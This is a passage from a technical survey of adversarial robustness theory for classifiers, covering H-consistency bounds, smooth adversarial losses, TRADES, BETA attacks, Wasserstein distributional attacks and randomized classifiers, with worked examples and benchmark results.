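With ρ = 1, the function 4(0.5 − x) has a surrogate risk of 0.6 and the constant score 1 has a surrogate risk of 0.5, so minimizing the surrogate selects the wrong function, as in the earlier class of two functions. A smaller ρ solves the problem here because functions in the class can then reach margins at which the loss is low.

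*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) gives realizable problems, where some function in H labels everything correctly, as an example of zero gaps. The problem above is realizable, so zero gaps must require a further condition. For ordinary classification, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) state in *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds* that the class must also be closed under scaling, so that the learner can multiply a correct function by any constant.

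### Bounds for the ρ-margin loss

The main adversarial bound for the ρ-margin loss follows from a comparison at a single input x. Assume that H is symmetric, meaning that it contains −h whenever it contains h, and that the label +1 is at least as likely as −1 at x. Let m(x) be the highest minimum score that any function in H achieves over the ball around x (strictly, a supremum of infima), and let s(x) = min(1, m(x)/ρ). The comparison then has three cases.

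- If h is positive on the whole ball, its conditional zero-one risk is 1 − η, the minimum. The lowest conditional surrogate risk is 1 − ηs(x).
- If h changes sign on the ball, both conditional risks are 1. The zero-one risk is η above its minimum, and the surrogate risk is ηs(x) above its own.
- If h has the wrong sign on the whole ball, the zero-one risk is 2η − 1 above its minimum, and the surrogate risk is at least (2η − 1)s(x) above its own.

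The excess zero-one risk is therefore at most the excess surrogate risk divided by s(x). Let s be the smallest value of s(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

R^ε(h) − inf_H R^ε + M(H) ≤ (1/s) · [R^ε_φ(h) − inf_H R^ε_φ + M_φ(H)].

The gaps appear because the argument compares h with the best function at each input, while the bound compares it with the best single function in H.

Awasthi and colleagues worked out the constant for two classes of functions on the unit ball. For linear functions w·x + b with ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B, inputs near the origin determine s, because w·x contributes little there, and this gives s = min(B, ρ)/ρ. For networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, they replace B with ΛB, where Λ limits the total size of the output weights. With B = 0.5 and ρ = 1, for example, s is 0.5 in the linear case and the bound has a constant of 2.

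The constant grows without limit as B goes to zero, so the bound gives no guarantee for linear functions without an intercept. This is consistent with their theorem that no continuous surrogate is H-consistent against an adversary for linear functions w·x on the plane with weight vectors of length at most 1.

If B ≥ ρ, then s = 1, and both losses have the same minimum, min(η, 1 − η), at every input. The terms for the best risks and the gaps then cancel, leaving

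R^ε(h) ≤ R^ε_φ(h).

This only restates that the ρ-margin loss is never below the zero-one loss. Awasthi and colleagues call such cases trivial, but defend the bounds by arguing that no better ones of this form exist. In their simulation of the adversarial bounds, this is exactly the inequality they check. This inequality is still at least as strong as the one with the approximation error δ that Frank and Niles-Weed derived from their bound over all functions.

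A small excess surrogate risk therefore does not guarantee a small excess error if the gap is large. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) describes the same limitation in ordinary classification, where reducing the surrogate excess to zero within a class does not generally reduce the zero-one excess to zero.

### Convex and symmetric losses

For the losses that practitioners use most, Awasthi and colleagues proved a negative result. It covers convex losses, and also symmetric losses, for which φ(α) + φ(−α) is constant, such as the sigmoid. The class must contain the zero function and, for at least one input, a function that is positive on the whole ball and another that is negative on the whole ball. Linear functions with an intercept and the one-hidden-layer networks both qualify. For such a class, any Γ that makes the H-consistency bound true on every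 distribution satisfies

Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t ≥ 0.

Even when the surrogate excess is zero, the bound on the excess error is then at least 1/2. A classifier that always predicts the same label satisfies this bound when the labels are equally common.

The convention for a score of zero matters little here. Even if zero is assigned a fixed sign, Γ(t) ≥ 1/2 still holds for every t > 0 for linear functions with an intercept, because this class includes sequences of functions that change sign on the ball and shrink towards zero.

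Awasthi and colleagues then recovered bounds for the hinge and sigmoid losses under Massart's noise condition, which requires η(x) to be at least β away from 1/2 at almost every input. For the hinge loss and linear functions with B ≥ 1, the constant is

(1 + 2β)/(4β).

The constant comes from functions that change sign on the ball. Their conditional zero-one risk exceeds the minimum by η, and their hinge risk exceeds its minimum by at least 2η − 1. The ratio of the first excess to the second is largest at η = 1/2 + β. The constant is therefore 1 when the labels are certain (β = 1/2), 3 when β = 0.1 and 25.5 when β = 0.01.

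This looks like a way to rescue convex losses, but the gap can cancel the benefit. Return to the two inputs with ε = 0.6. The labels are certain, so Massart's condition holds with β = 1/2. The linear functions (x − 0.5)/n slope the wrong way and have an adversarial classification risk of 1, while their adversarial hinge risk, 1 + 1.1/n, tends to the minimum of 1. The gaps are 1 for the hinge loss and 1/2 for the zero-one loss, so the bound reads

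excess error ≤ 1.1/n + 1 − 1/2.

It allows an excess error of 1/2 in the limit, and these functions have exactly that excess error. Massart's condition restricts the labels at the original inputs but not at the perturbed ones.

### The multi-class bounds

With more than two classes, the learner assigns a score h(x, y) to every label y and predicts the label with the highest score. The multi-class paper builds three losses by applying a function φ to these scores or to differences between them, and the adversary maximizes each loss over the ball. When φ is the ρ-margin loss, all three have an adversarial H-consistency bound for symmetric hypothesis classes, again with minimizability gaps.

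| Family | Loss for the true label y | Further condition for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Max | φ of the lead of y over its strongest rival | none, but the constant depends on the class |
| Sum | sum of φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) over the other labels y′ | at each input, some function keeps all scores at least ρ apart and in the same order on the ball |
| Constrained | sum of φ(−h(x, y′)) over the other labels y′, with scores that add up to zero | at each input, some function keeps the scores of all but the most likely label at −ρ or below on the ball |

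The constant is 1 for the sum and constrained families. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that no family has a useful adversarial bound when φ is convex. They state this theorem for two classes, which is enough to rule out a general guarantee.

### Replacing the ρ-margin loss with a smooth upper bound

*Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduced smooth adversarial losses to avoid the zero gradients of the ρ-margin loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) developed a version in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* based on cross-entropy and related losses, which they call comp-sum losses.

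A comp-sum loss applies an increasing, concave function Φ to a sum of exponentials:

Φ(Σ exp(h(x, y′) − h(x, y))), with the sum over all labels y′ other than y.

This loss is cross-entropy when Φ(u) = ln(1 + u). Changing a parameter τ changes Φ and gives other losses, including the sum of exponentials itself at τ = 0 and the mean absolute error at τ = 2.

Mao and colleagues start from an adversarial loss that uses the ρ-margin loss φ_ρ in place of the exponential. Let Δ(x) be the list of differences between the true label's score and each of the other n − 1 scores. They bound the worst loss over the perturbation ball in three steps.

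1. Φ never increases faster than its argument. The worst loss therefore exceeds the loss at the clean input by at most the largest increase in the sum of the φ_ρ terms.
2. The slope of φ_ρ is at most 1/ρ in absolute value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most √(n − 1)/ρ times the distance ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖.
3. φ_ρ(u) ≤ exp(−u/ρ) for every u. The loss at the clean input is therefore at most the ordinary comp-sum loss with all scores divided by ρ.

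The resulting upper bound is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss:

(comp-sum loss of h/ρ at the clean input) + ν · sup ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖, where ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ.

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean data, and the second penalizes changes in the score differences within the ball. For two classes and a score function f, cross-entropy gives the loss ln(1 + e^(−yf(x)/ρ)) + ν · sup |f(x′) − f(x)|, which is convex in f. With ρ = ν = 1, a clean margin of 1, and a margin that varies by up to 0.6 within the ball, the loss is 0.31 + 0.6 = 0.91.

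Mao and colleagues derive a guarantee by inserting this upper bound into an H-consistency bound for the underlying ρ-margin loss. Write R_smooth for the smooth risk, and R_ρ and M_ρ for the risk and gap of the underlying loss. The guarantee is

R^ε(h) − inf_H R^ε ≤ c · [R_smooth(h) − inf_H R_ρ + M_ρ(H)] − M(H).

They give the constant as c = Φ(1), which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for cross-entropy, but this is too small. If all the data sit at one input with label +1 and h is negative on the whole ball, the excess error is 1 and the excess of the underlying loss is ln 2, so c must be at least 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44. The reciprocal 1/Φ(1) works for two classes and leaves the form of the bound unchanged.

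A more serious limitation is that the bracket subtracts the lowest risk of the underlying loss. This can be well below the lowest smooth risk, in which case the bracket stays positive even when the smooth risk is minimized. For example, the earlier functions f_n have scores of ±1/n on pure label noise. Their clean cross-entropy tends to ln 2, and the penalty, at most 2ν/n, tends to zero. No function has a smooth risk below ln 2 on this data, so the f_n minimize the smooth risk in the limit, but their adversarial classification risk stays at 1 instead of 1/2.

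With c = 1/ln 2, the guarantee allows an excess error of exactly 1/2 here. The smooth loss therefore has a valid bound but is not adversarially consistent for every distribution.

Mao and colleagues also write that the gaps in their adversarial bounds are zero in most common cases. Over all measurable functions, the gaps are zero only if the adversary does not change the lowest possible risk. This condition holds if the classes are far enough apart, but not in the Gaussian example or on other data where an attack makes some errors unavoidable.

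### The relation to TRADES

The smooth loss resembles the one used in TRADES, a training method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES also adds a stability penalty to the cross-entropy on clean data. Its penalty is a multiple of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the predicted label probabilities at x and those at x′.

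The two penalties differ most for confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes and the adversary reduces the true label's score lead from 20 to 15. The predicted probability changes by less than one millionth, so the TRADES penalty is almost zero, but the smooth loss adds 5ν. The smooth loss therefore limits how fast the scores can vary, even where the adversary cannot change the predicted label.

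Awasthi et al. (2023) proved that the TRADES loss is not H-consistent in general, and contrasted it with their own smooth loss, PSAL. A bound links the comp-sum version to the ρ-margin loss, but the functions f_n are a counterexample to consistency for both this version and TRADES. The probabilities predicted by f_n all approach 1/2, so the divergence between them tends to zero.

### Experiments on image classification

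Mao and colleagues compared ADV-COMP-SUM, a training algorithm based on their loss, with TRADES on three sets of small colour images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain objects and animals in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house-number digits. The adversary could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range.

They followed the training procedure that Gowal and colleagues published for TRADES in 2020. They trained wide residual networks, written WRN-depth-width, for 400 epochs without extra data, and generated the training attacks with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For ADV-COMP-SUM on CIFAR-10 they set τ = 0.4, and they report that other common values, including τ = 1 (cross-entropy), gave similar results.

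They tested each network with 40 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger, standard combination of attacks. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs, with TRADES first and ADV-COMP-SUM second.

| Data and network | Clean images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 → 86.16 | 57.90 → 59.35 | 57.05 → 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 → 85.59 | 57.54 → 58.92 | 56.70 → 57.41 |
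| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 → 84.50 | 55.92 → 57.28 | 55.19 → 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 → 63.10 | 31.39 → 33.76 | 29.93 → 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 → 93.98 | 61.01 → 62.97 | 57.84 → 58.13 |

ADV-COMP-SUM did better in every comparison without losing clean accuracy. But under AutoAttack, its gains on CIFAR-10 were only about half as large as under PGD, and its gain on SVHN fell from 1.96 points to 0.29. Part of the improvement under PGD was therefore probably due to the weaker attack missing more of the errors.

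These results are now of historical interest. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation budget, about 16 points above the best result in the table. They used a larger network and large amounts of synthetic training images, so the choice between these two losses explains little of the difference.

### How much of the gain comes from consistency

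Because the networks and training schedule were the same, the gains over TRADES most likely come from the loss. Consistency is a much less certain explanation, because neither loss is consistent on every distribution, and both fail on the same noise example.

The theory also does not cover the experiments. Mao and colleagues set ρ = ν = 1, but their derivation requires ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ, where n is the number of classes. With ρ = 1, ν must be at least 3 for ten classes and almost 10 for a hundred. The loss they trained with is therefore not guaranteed to lie above the adversarial ρ-margin loss, and their bound does not apply to it.

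The similar results for τ = 0.4 and τ = 1 suggest that the exact form of the clean loss mattered little and that the penalty was the main difference from TRADES. The penalty regularizes the network by limiting changes in the scores and also gives gradient descent a signal at confident predictions. Either effect could improve accuracy even if consistency played no role. A more direct test would compare a consistent loss with an inconsistent one under the same penalty, but Mao and colleagues report no such comparison.

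Mao and colleagues' experiments without an adversary show how much optimization can matter. The mean absolute error has an H-consistency bound that is linear in the surrogate excess, while the bound for cross-entropy grows with its square root, which is weaker for small excesses. Yet a 34-layer residual network reached 70.93% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and only 8.99% with the mean absolute error. They note that the bound for the mean absolute error has a constant proportional to the number of classes, and that the loss is hard to optimize with deep networks.

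### Adversarial H-consistency since 2023

In 2025, Yutao Zhong's dissertation, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, brought together the binary, multi-class and smooth-loss results. Its adversarial bounds still include the minimizability gaps. More recent work on H-consistency, such as *Linear-Core Surrogates*, concerns ordinary classification and structured prediction, where outputs are objects such as sequences.

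In 2025, Frank proved adversarial surrogate risk bounds for learners that may use any measurable function, and left open whether these could improve the adversarial H-consistency bounds. Frank's bounds compare a function with the optimum of the whole game, so they avoid the gap that arises from treating each ball separately. A version for a restricted class would still have to account for functions outside the class, as the example with slopes of at most 4 illustrates.

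## 2023–2025: what the attacker should maximize

In adversarial training, the learner usually minimizes the same surrogate loss that the attacker maximizes. Research on consistency examines whether this loss suits the learner. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) asked whether the attacker should be maximizing it.

The learner and the attacker need different properties from a loss. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the zero-one loss, so a learner who brings it close to zero also brings the error rate close to zero. An attacker who increases this bound is not guaranteed to cause an error, because the loss can be large while the prediction is still right.

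This difficulty does not arise with two classes, because the point in the ball with the highest loss also has the lowest margin. With K classes, a wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, because the true label has a probability of at most 1/2, but a correct prediction can have any loss below ln K. These ranges overlap between 0.69 and 1.10 for three classes, and between 0.69 and 6.91 for a thousand.

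### A larger loss without an error

Robey and colleagues give a three-class example. A linear classifier assigns the input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), its true class is the first, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

| Perturbation | Scores | Predicted probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.551 | right |
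| (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.970 | right |
| (0.8, 0.8)/√2 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.920 | wrong |

The perturbation (0, 0.8) has the highest cross-entropy in the ball. It takes probability from the true class but divides it equally between the two rivals, so neither overtakes it. The perturbation in the last row leaves the true class with slightly more probability but still causes an error, because most of the rest goes to one rival. An attacker who maximized cross-entropy exactly would wrongly conclude that this input is safe. The same happens at every budget between about 0.71, where errors first become possible, and 1.

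### Separate objectives for the two players

Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximize the lead of a wrong class over the true one. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, now at the perturbation η* that the attacker finds:

minimize over f: E[ℓ(f(x + η*), y)],

where η* maximizes max over j ≠ y of [f_j(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] over ‖η‖ ≤ ε.

This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimization problem contains the solution of another. The attacker and the defender optimize different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

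If the largest lead is positive, η* causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation within the budget does. The attacker therefore solves the zero-one problem exactly, using an objective with useful gradients. In the example, the attacker picks the last row of the table, or its mirror image, with a lead of 0.13.

Their attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack":

1. For each wrong class, start a separate perturbation and take gradient steps that raise that class's lead, returning to the ε-ball after each step.
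2. Keep the perturbation with the largest lead.

The training method, BETA-AT, runs this attack on each example and then takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy at the perturbed input. The exactness result assumes the attacker finds the global maximum, but for a neural network each search can stop at a local maximum, so BETA can still miss errors.

### What the new formulation changes for the learner

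Robey and colleagues write that the shared surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This is right about the attack but too strong about training. If the ball contains an error, η* is one, and its cross-entropy is at least ln 2. Hence

1{error somewhere in the ball} ≤ ℓ(f(x + η*), y)/ln 2 ≤ max over η of ℓ(f(x + η), y)/ln 2.

Both training objectives are therefore upper bounds on the adversarial classification risk if the attacker solves its problem exactly. The bilevel objective gives the tighter bound. In the three-class example, its bound is 1.33 and the other is 1.40.

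A tighter bound does not make the loss consistent. With two classes, both attackers choose the same perturbation, so the bilevel problem is ordinary adversarial training and the functions with scores of ±1/n are still a counterexample for the logistic loss. Changing the attacker cannot remove this failure, but using a loss that meets Frank and Niles-Weed's condition does. Robey and colleagues leave an analysis of BETA in terms of that condition to future work.

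### What is lost outside the zero-sum game

The strong duality theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed concerns two classes and a single payoff. With three or more classes, the bilevel game has two payoffs, so the two orders of play have no common value.

Several useful consequences of duality are lost when the game is not zero-sum. In the zero-sum game, the learner's best response to any fixed attack gives a lower bound on the best achievable surrogate risk, which shows how much room for improvement remains. This bound can fail in the non-zero-sum game because η* may cause less cross-entropy than the fixed attack does. Frank and Niles-Weed also offered a possible explanation for transfer attacks, that one attack is the strongest against every optimal classifier, but the non-zero-sum game does not guarantee that such an attack exists.

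The gradient step also loses its justification. When the attacker maximizes the learner's own loss and the worst perturbation is unique, the learner can hold that perturbation fixed and still get the correct gradient of the worst-case loss. BETA-AT holds η* fixed too, but changing the network's weights also moves η*, which can change the cross-entropy to first order. In the three-class example, moving η* along the edge of the ball toward (0, 0.8) raises the cross-entropy. A BETA-AT step may therefore increase the objective it is meant to reduce, even if the step is arbitrarily small and the attack is exact.

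Changing the learner's loss can restore the zero-sum game. If the loss depends only on the margin, meaning the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and never increases with it, then the perturbation that BETA seeks also maximizes the learner's loss. The ρ-margin loss applied to this margin is an example. The mismatch between the players' objectives comes from losses such as cross-entropy, which also depend on the scores of the remaining classes.

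### Robust overfitting and the cost of BETA

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They studied robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls. The table compares the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation data, with the last. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified examples, and APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size. The number after each method is the number of attack steps in training, and accuracies are in percent.

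| Training method | Clean images, best → last | 40-step PGD, best → last | APGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 83.71 → 83.21 | 45.91 → 39.45 | 44.36 → 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 | 81.64 → 81.42 | 47.76 → 42.92 | 43.34 → 41.33 |
| MART, 10 | 78.80 → 77.20 | 48.41 → 41.55 | 45.00 → 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 85.37 → 85.30 | 45.22 → 45.00 | 44.32 → 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 82.11 → 81.72 | 49.20 → 48.70 | 45.27 → 45.25 |

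BETA-AT loses little robustness between its best and last checkpoints, and its last checkpoint is more robust than those of the other methods. With ten steps, its best checkpoint is no more robust than theirs. The size of the benefit also depends on the attack used for testing. Standard PGD training loses 6.5 points from best to last checkpoint under 40-step PGD, but only 1.7 under APGD. Its last checkpoint scores higher under APGD than under 40-step PGD, although APGD is usually the stronger attack, so the 6.5-point drop may overstate the overfitting.

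Robey and colleagues attribute the result to the correct attack objective, but BETA-AT also uses far more computation. With ten classes, it runs nine searches per example where PGD runs one. In their timing comparison, PGD and TRADES use at most 20 steps, so it is unclear how either would do with equal computation.

As a test-time attack, BETA comes close to AutoAttack. On nine leading robust CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA left accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, and ran about five times faster on average. This supports attacking each wrong class separately, as APGD-T, a component of AutoAttack, already did. With the same number of steps, APGD-T did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine models and tied on the ninth. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, repeats the case for the non-zero-sum game.

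### Reflected losses for two-layer networks

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, changed the attacker's loss for two classes, where the exact maximizer was already right. Their learner minimizes the logistic loss φ, and their attacker maximizes its reflection about the origin,

−φ(−α) = −ln(1 + e^α).

They motivate this choice by noting that the reflected loss is a lower bound on the zero-one loss. This bound alone is weak support for the choice, since the reflected loss is negative everywhere. Both losses fall as the margin rises, so they also have the same maximizers.

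The logistic and reflected losses differ in their gradients. At a margin of 5, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.007 and the reflected loss has a slope of −0.993, so an attack on a confident, correct prediction starts with a gradient about 150 times as large if it uses the reflected loss.

Their experiments on the handwritten digits 0 and 1 fit this explanation. Against a network trained without an adversary, PGD with a Euclidean budget of 2 caused an error rate of 0.3% with the ordinary loss and 25.6% with the reflected one. Reflection made no difference for two attacks that use only the sign of the gradient. Reflection also helped in training. Networks trained with ordinary Euclidean PGD had an error rate of 3.4% under the reflected Euclidean attack, compared with 0.8% for networks trained with the reflected version.

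Mianjy and Arora also prove a guarantee for the attack. The network has one hidden layer of m leaky rectified linear units, which multiply negative inputs by a slope α between 0 and 1. Its output weights are fixed at ±κ, and training adjusts only the hidden weights. Suppose some perturbation gives the wrong label a probability q*, and let q be the probability after T steps of PGD with a sufficiently small step size s. Then

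q* ≤ 2q + 4ε²/(sT).

If q is small after a long attack, the inequality implies that q* is below 1/2 and that no perturbation of the kind the theorem covers exists. It never ensures that PGD itself finds an error, because q* can't exceed 1.

The theorem covers only perturbations that fool the network by a wide enough margin. With the hidden weights scaled to norm 1, the perturbed score must have the wrong sign and an absolute value of at least 2(1 − α)κ√m·ε. A perturbation of size ε can change the scaled score by at most κ√m·ε. If α is 1/2 or less, the original score must therefore already be zero or have the wrong sign, so the guarantee excludes every attack that reverses a strictly correct prediction. Mianjy and Arora point out that a smaller κ lowers the required score, but it also shrinks the network's scores in the same proportion, so the restriction remains.

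When α = 1 and the network is linear, the restriction disappears and the training guarantee covers all perturbations within the budget. The guarantee assumes that the inputs are bounded and that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with a margin γ larger than ε. Training needs on the order of 1/((γ − ε)²ξ²) examples to reach an expected adversarial error of at most 2ξ. Unlike Li and Telgarsky's result, the theorem holds for any width and any bounded initialization, and it accounts for the computation needed to find the attacks. But the lowest adversarial error on such data is zero, and convex losses are already consistent in that case.

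With more than two classes, the attacker has to decide which wrong class to favour. Mianjy and Arora chose the wrong class with the highest score, and gave an example where this fails. The scores are 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, the input is (1, 0), the first class is correct, and the budget is 0.3. The second class has the higher score of the two wrong classes, but its score cannot exceed the first class's within the budget. The third class has the lowest score at the input, but at (1, 0.3) it scores 3 and the first class scores 2. BETA would find this attack because it tries every class.

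The reflected loss did not help on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with 16 attack steps at a budget of 8/255 reached 48.9% accuracy under attack with the ordinary loss and 48.8% with the reflected one. Training lasted only 20 epochs, so the experiment gives little information about robust overfitting.

### An attacker with a shared budget

The attackers above have a separate budget for each input. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) considers a budget that the attacker can spread over the whole dataset. In a Wasserstein ball of order p, the average of (distance moved)^p may not exceed ε^p. The usual adversary corresponds to p = ∞.

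Suppose half the examples lie 0.5ε from the nearest error and the other half lie 1.5ε away. An attacker with p = ∞ can cause errors on 50% of them. With p = 2, moving the nearer half to errors uses an eighth of the budget, and the attacker can use the rest on the farther half to raise the error rate to 89%. With p = 1, the attacker can reach 100%.

When examples share one attack budget, the attacker's choice of loss matters even for two classes. Moving a misclassified example farther past the boundary raises the cross-entropy but adds no error. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy may therefore move such examples farther with budget that could have pushed another example across.

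In a 2026 revision under a new title, Le and colleagues define misalignment by how a loss ranks classifiers. A surrogate is aligned if, for every dataset, every budget and every pair of classifiers, the one with the higher worst-case error also has the higher worst-case surrogate risk, and conversely. They prove that a loss is aligned only if it equals

b_y + a · 1{prediction is wrong}, with a > 0.

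This is the zero-one loss, apart from its scale and a constant for each label. The result holds for every p from 1 to ∞.

They also show that for many losses, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss, a classifier with a worst-case error arbitrarily close to 1 can have a lower surrogate risk than one with no errors. Their construction for p = ∞ can be illustrated using the logistic loss and a dataset with 90% of the points at 0 and 10% at 3ε, all with label +1.

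- The first classifier has a score of 10 everywhere except at ε, where its score is −0.01. The attacker can move the mass at 0 to ε, so the worst-case error is 90% and the logistic risk is 0.628.
- The second has a score of 0.01 everywhere. It makes no errors, but its logistic risk is 0.688.

Misalignment is a much weaker defect than inconsistency. On these data, the logistic loss is consistent because a large positive constant score brings both risks to their minimum. The ρ-margin loss is also misaligned, although it is consistent on every distribution. Le and colleagues' theorem gives the same answer without an adversary, so the attack does not cause the disagreement. Misalignment matters when someone compares two imperfect models by their adversarial cross-entropy. Le and colleagues compared eight CIFAR-10 models with a reference model, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy and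 higher cross-entropy than the reference under attack for all three values of p they tried.

Their Wasserstein distributional attack uses a surrogate, if at all, only to search for promising positions. It has two stages:

1. For each example, collect candidate positions from one or more existing attacks, or from a new search that follows the gradient of a rival's lead until the prediction changes. Repeated halving of the last step then locates an error close to the boundary.
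2. Solve a linear program that divides each example's mass among its candidates so as to maximize the classification error within the shared budget.

The second stage makes a large difference when p = 2. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributional Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a version of PGD for distributional attackers, which reduced the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 84.6% to 46.7%. The linear program reduced it to 31.4% using candidates from the same attack, including extra ones computed at a larger budget. With the new search, it fell to 25.2%. At p = 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy for all 18 models across three image datasets, with one tie at zero.

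For the usual adversary with p = ∞, the linear program picks the worst candidate for each example, and it changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points in the available comparisons. The new search was also weaker than existing attacks in this setting. Accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 network was 58.5% under the new search and 55.5% under AutoAttack, because the new search looks for the nearest error along a few gradient paths, while AutoAttack searches the ball more thoroughly.

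## 2020–2025: what randomized classifiers add

In the games described so far, the learner commits to one deterministic classifier, and the attacker knows what it will predict at every point. A randomized classifier makes its prediction partly by chance, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, assume that the attacker knows the classifier, including its probabilities, but can neither see nor influence the random draw.

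A learner can use randomness in three ways:

- **Mixing models.** The learner picks one of several models at random for each prediction. The attacker knows every model and its weight, but not which model will answer. Adding random noise to a model's weights or inputs amounts to mixing infinitely many models.
- **Sampling a label.** The learner turns the score f(x) into a probability and draws the label. The attacker knows the probability at every point, but not the label.
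- **Drawing a threshold.** The learner predicts +1 if f(x) exceeds a random number t. The attacker knows f and the distribution of t, but not t itself.

A randomized classifier predicts +1 at x with probability p(x). Its adversarial classification risk is the average, over the data, of the highest error probability in the ε-ball around each point.

This definition gives the attacker one attempt. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention other work in which the attacker can try several times and needs only one success. If the error probability at the worst point is 0.3, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.97, so randomness offers little protection against such an attacker.

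### The case for mixing

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proved that a mixture of two models can outperform any deterministic classifier. They also proved that the game has no saddle point if both players are deterministic. Their game penalizes the attacker, for example by λ times the share of points it moves. Because of this penalty, their results don't contradict Pydi and Jog's theorem, which gives the zero-one game a saddle point without randomization.

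The earlier inputs 0 and 1, with labels +1 and −1 and ε = 0.6, show the effect of a penalty with λ = 0.2. Classifier A predicts +1 to the left of 0.8 and −1 elsewhere, and classifier B does the same with a boundary at 0.2. Against A, the attacker moves only the input at 1, for a payoff of ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.4. No deterministic classifier can lower this payoff, since both inputs can reach 0.5 and any label there is wrong for one of them. Against an equal mixture of A and B, the attacker moves both inputs and succeeds on each half the time, for a payoff of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

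The mixture has the lower payoff only because the attacker incurs the penalty for moving two inputs instead of one. The error rate is 1/2 in both cases, so without the penalty the mixture has no advantage over A.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues removed the penalty and let both players randomize. The expected loss is linear in the learner's mixture and in the attacker's displaced distribution, so a standard minimax theorem applies. The theorem gives strong duality for any class of models and any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the zero-one loss for networks with continuous activation functions.

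If the attacker moves first, the learner gains nothing by randomizing, because some model in the mixture does at least as well on the perturbed data as the mixture does on average. The benefit of mixing therefore equals the duality gap of the deterministic game, which is zero if that game has a value.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of randomization with an example in which half the data lie at 0, labelled −1, and a quarter lie at each of −1 and 1, labelled +1. The attacker can move each point by 1. One classifier predicts +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other predicts +1 only to the right of 1/2. Each has an adversarial classification risk of 1. An equal mixture of the two has a risk of 3/4, because the attacker can move the point at 0 into only one of the two positive regions. The mixture improves on both of its members but not on the best deterministic classifier,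 since always predicting −1 has a risk of 1/2.

### Mixing cannot lower the optimal surrogate risk

For two classes and a learner who may use any measurable function, a short derivation from Frank and Niles-Weed's minimax theorem rules out any benefit for surrogate losses. Let V be the lowest adversarial surrogate risk of a single function, and let P* be an optimal attack. At a displaced point where the label is +1 with probability η*, a mixture has expected loss

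E_f[η*φ(f) + (1 − η*)φ(−f)] ≥ C*_φ(η*),

because the inequality holds for every f in the mixture. Averaged over the displaced data, the right side equals V by strong duality. The attacker can therefore force a risk of at least V on any mixture, and a single function already achieves V. The argument also holds when φ is not convex.

For convex losses, we can compare any particular mixture, optimal or not, with the single function f̄ = E[f] that averages its scores. By Jensen's inequality, at every point x′,

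φ(yf̄(x′)) ≤ E_f[φ(yf(x′))].

The inequality still holds after taking the maximum over each ball and then averaging over the data, so averaging the scores does at least as well as mixing the models. For example, if two models give a positive example scores of 3 and −1, an equal mixture has an expected logistic loss of 0.68, while the average score of 1 has a loss of 0.31.

This second argument fails for the ρ-margin loss. With ρ = 1, an equal mixture of the scores 1 and −1 has an expected loss of 1/2, but their average, zero, has a loss of 1. Every loss that is adversarially consistent on all distributions is non-convex, so Jensen's inequality does not justify averaging scores under such a loss.

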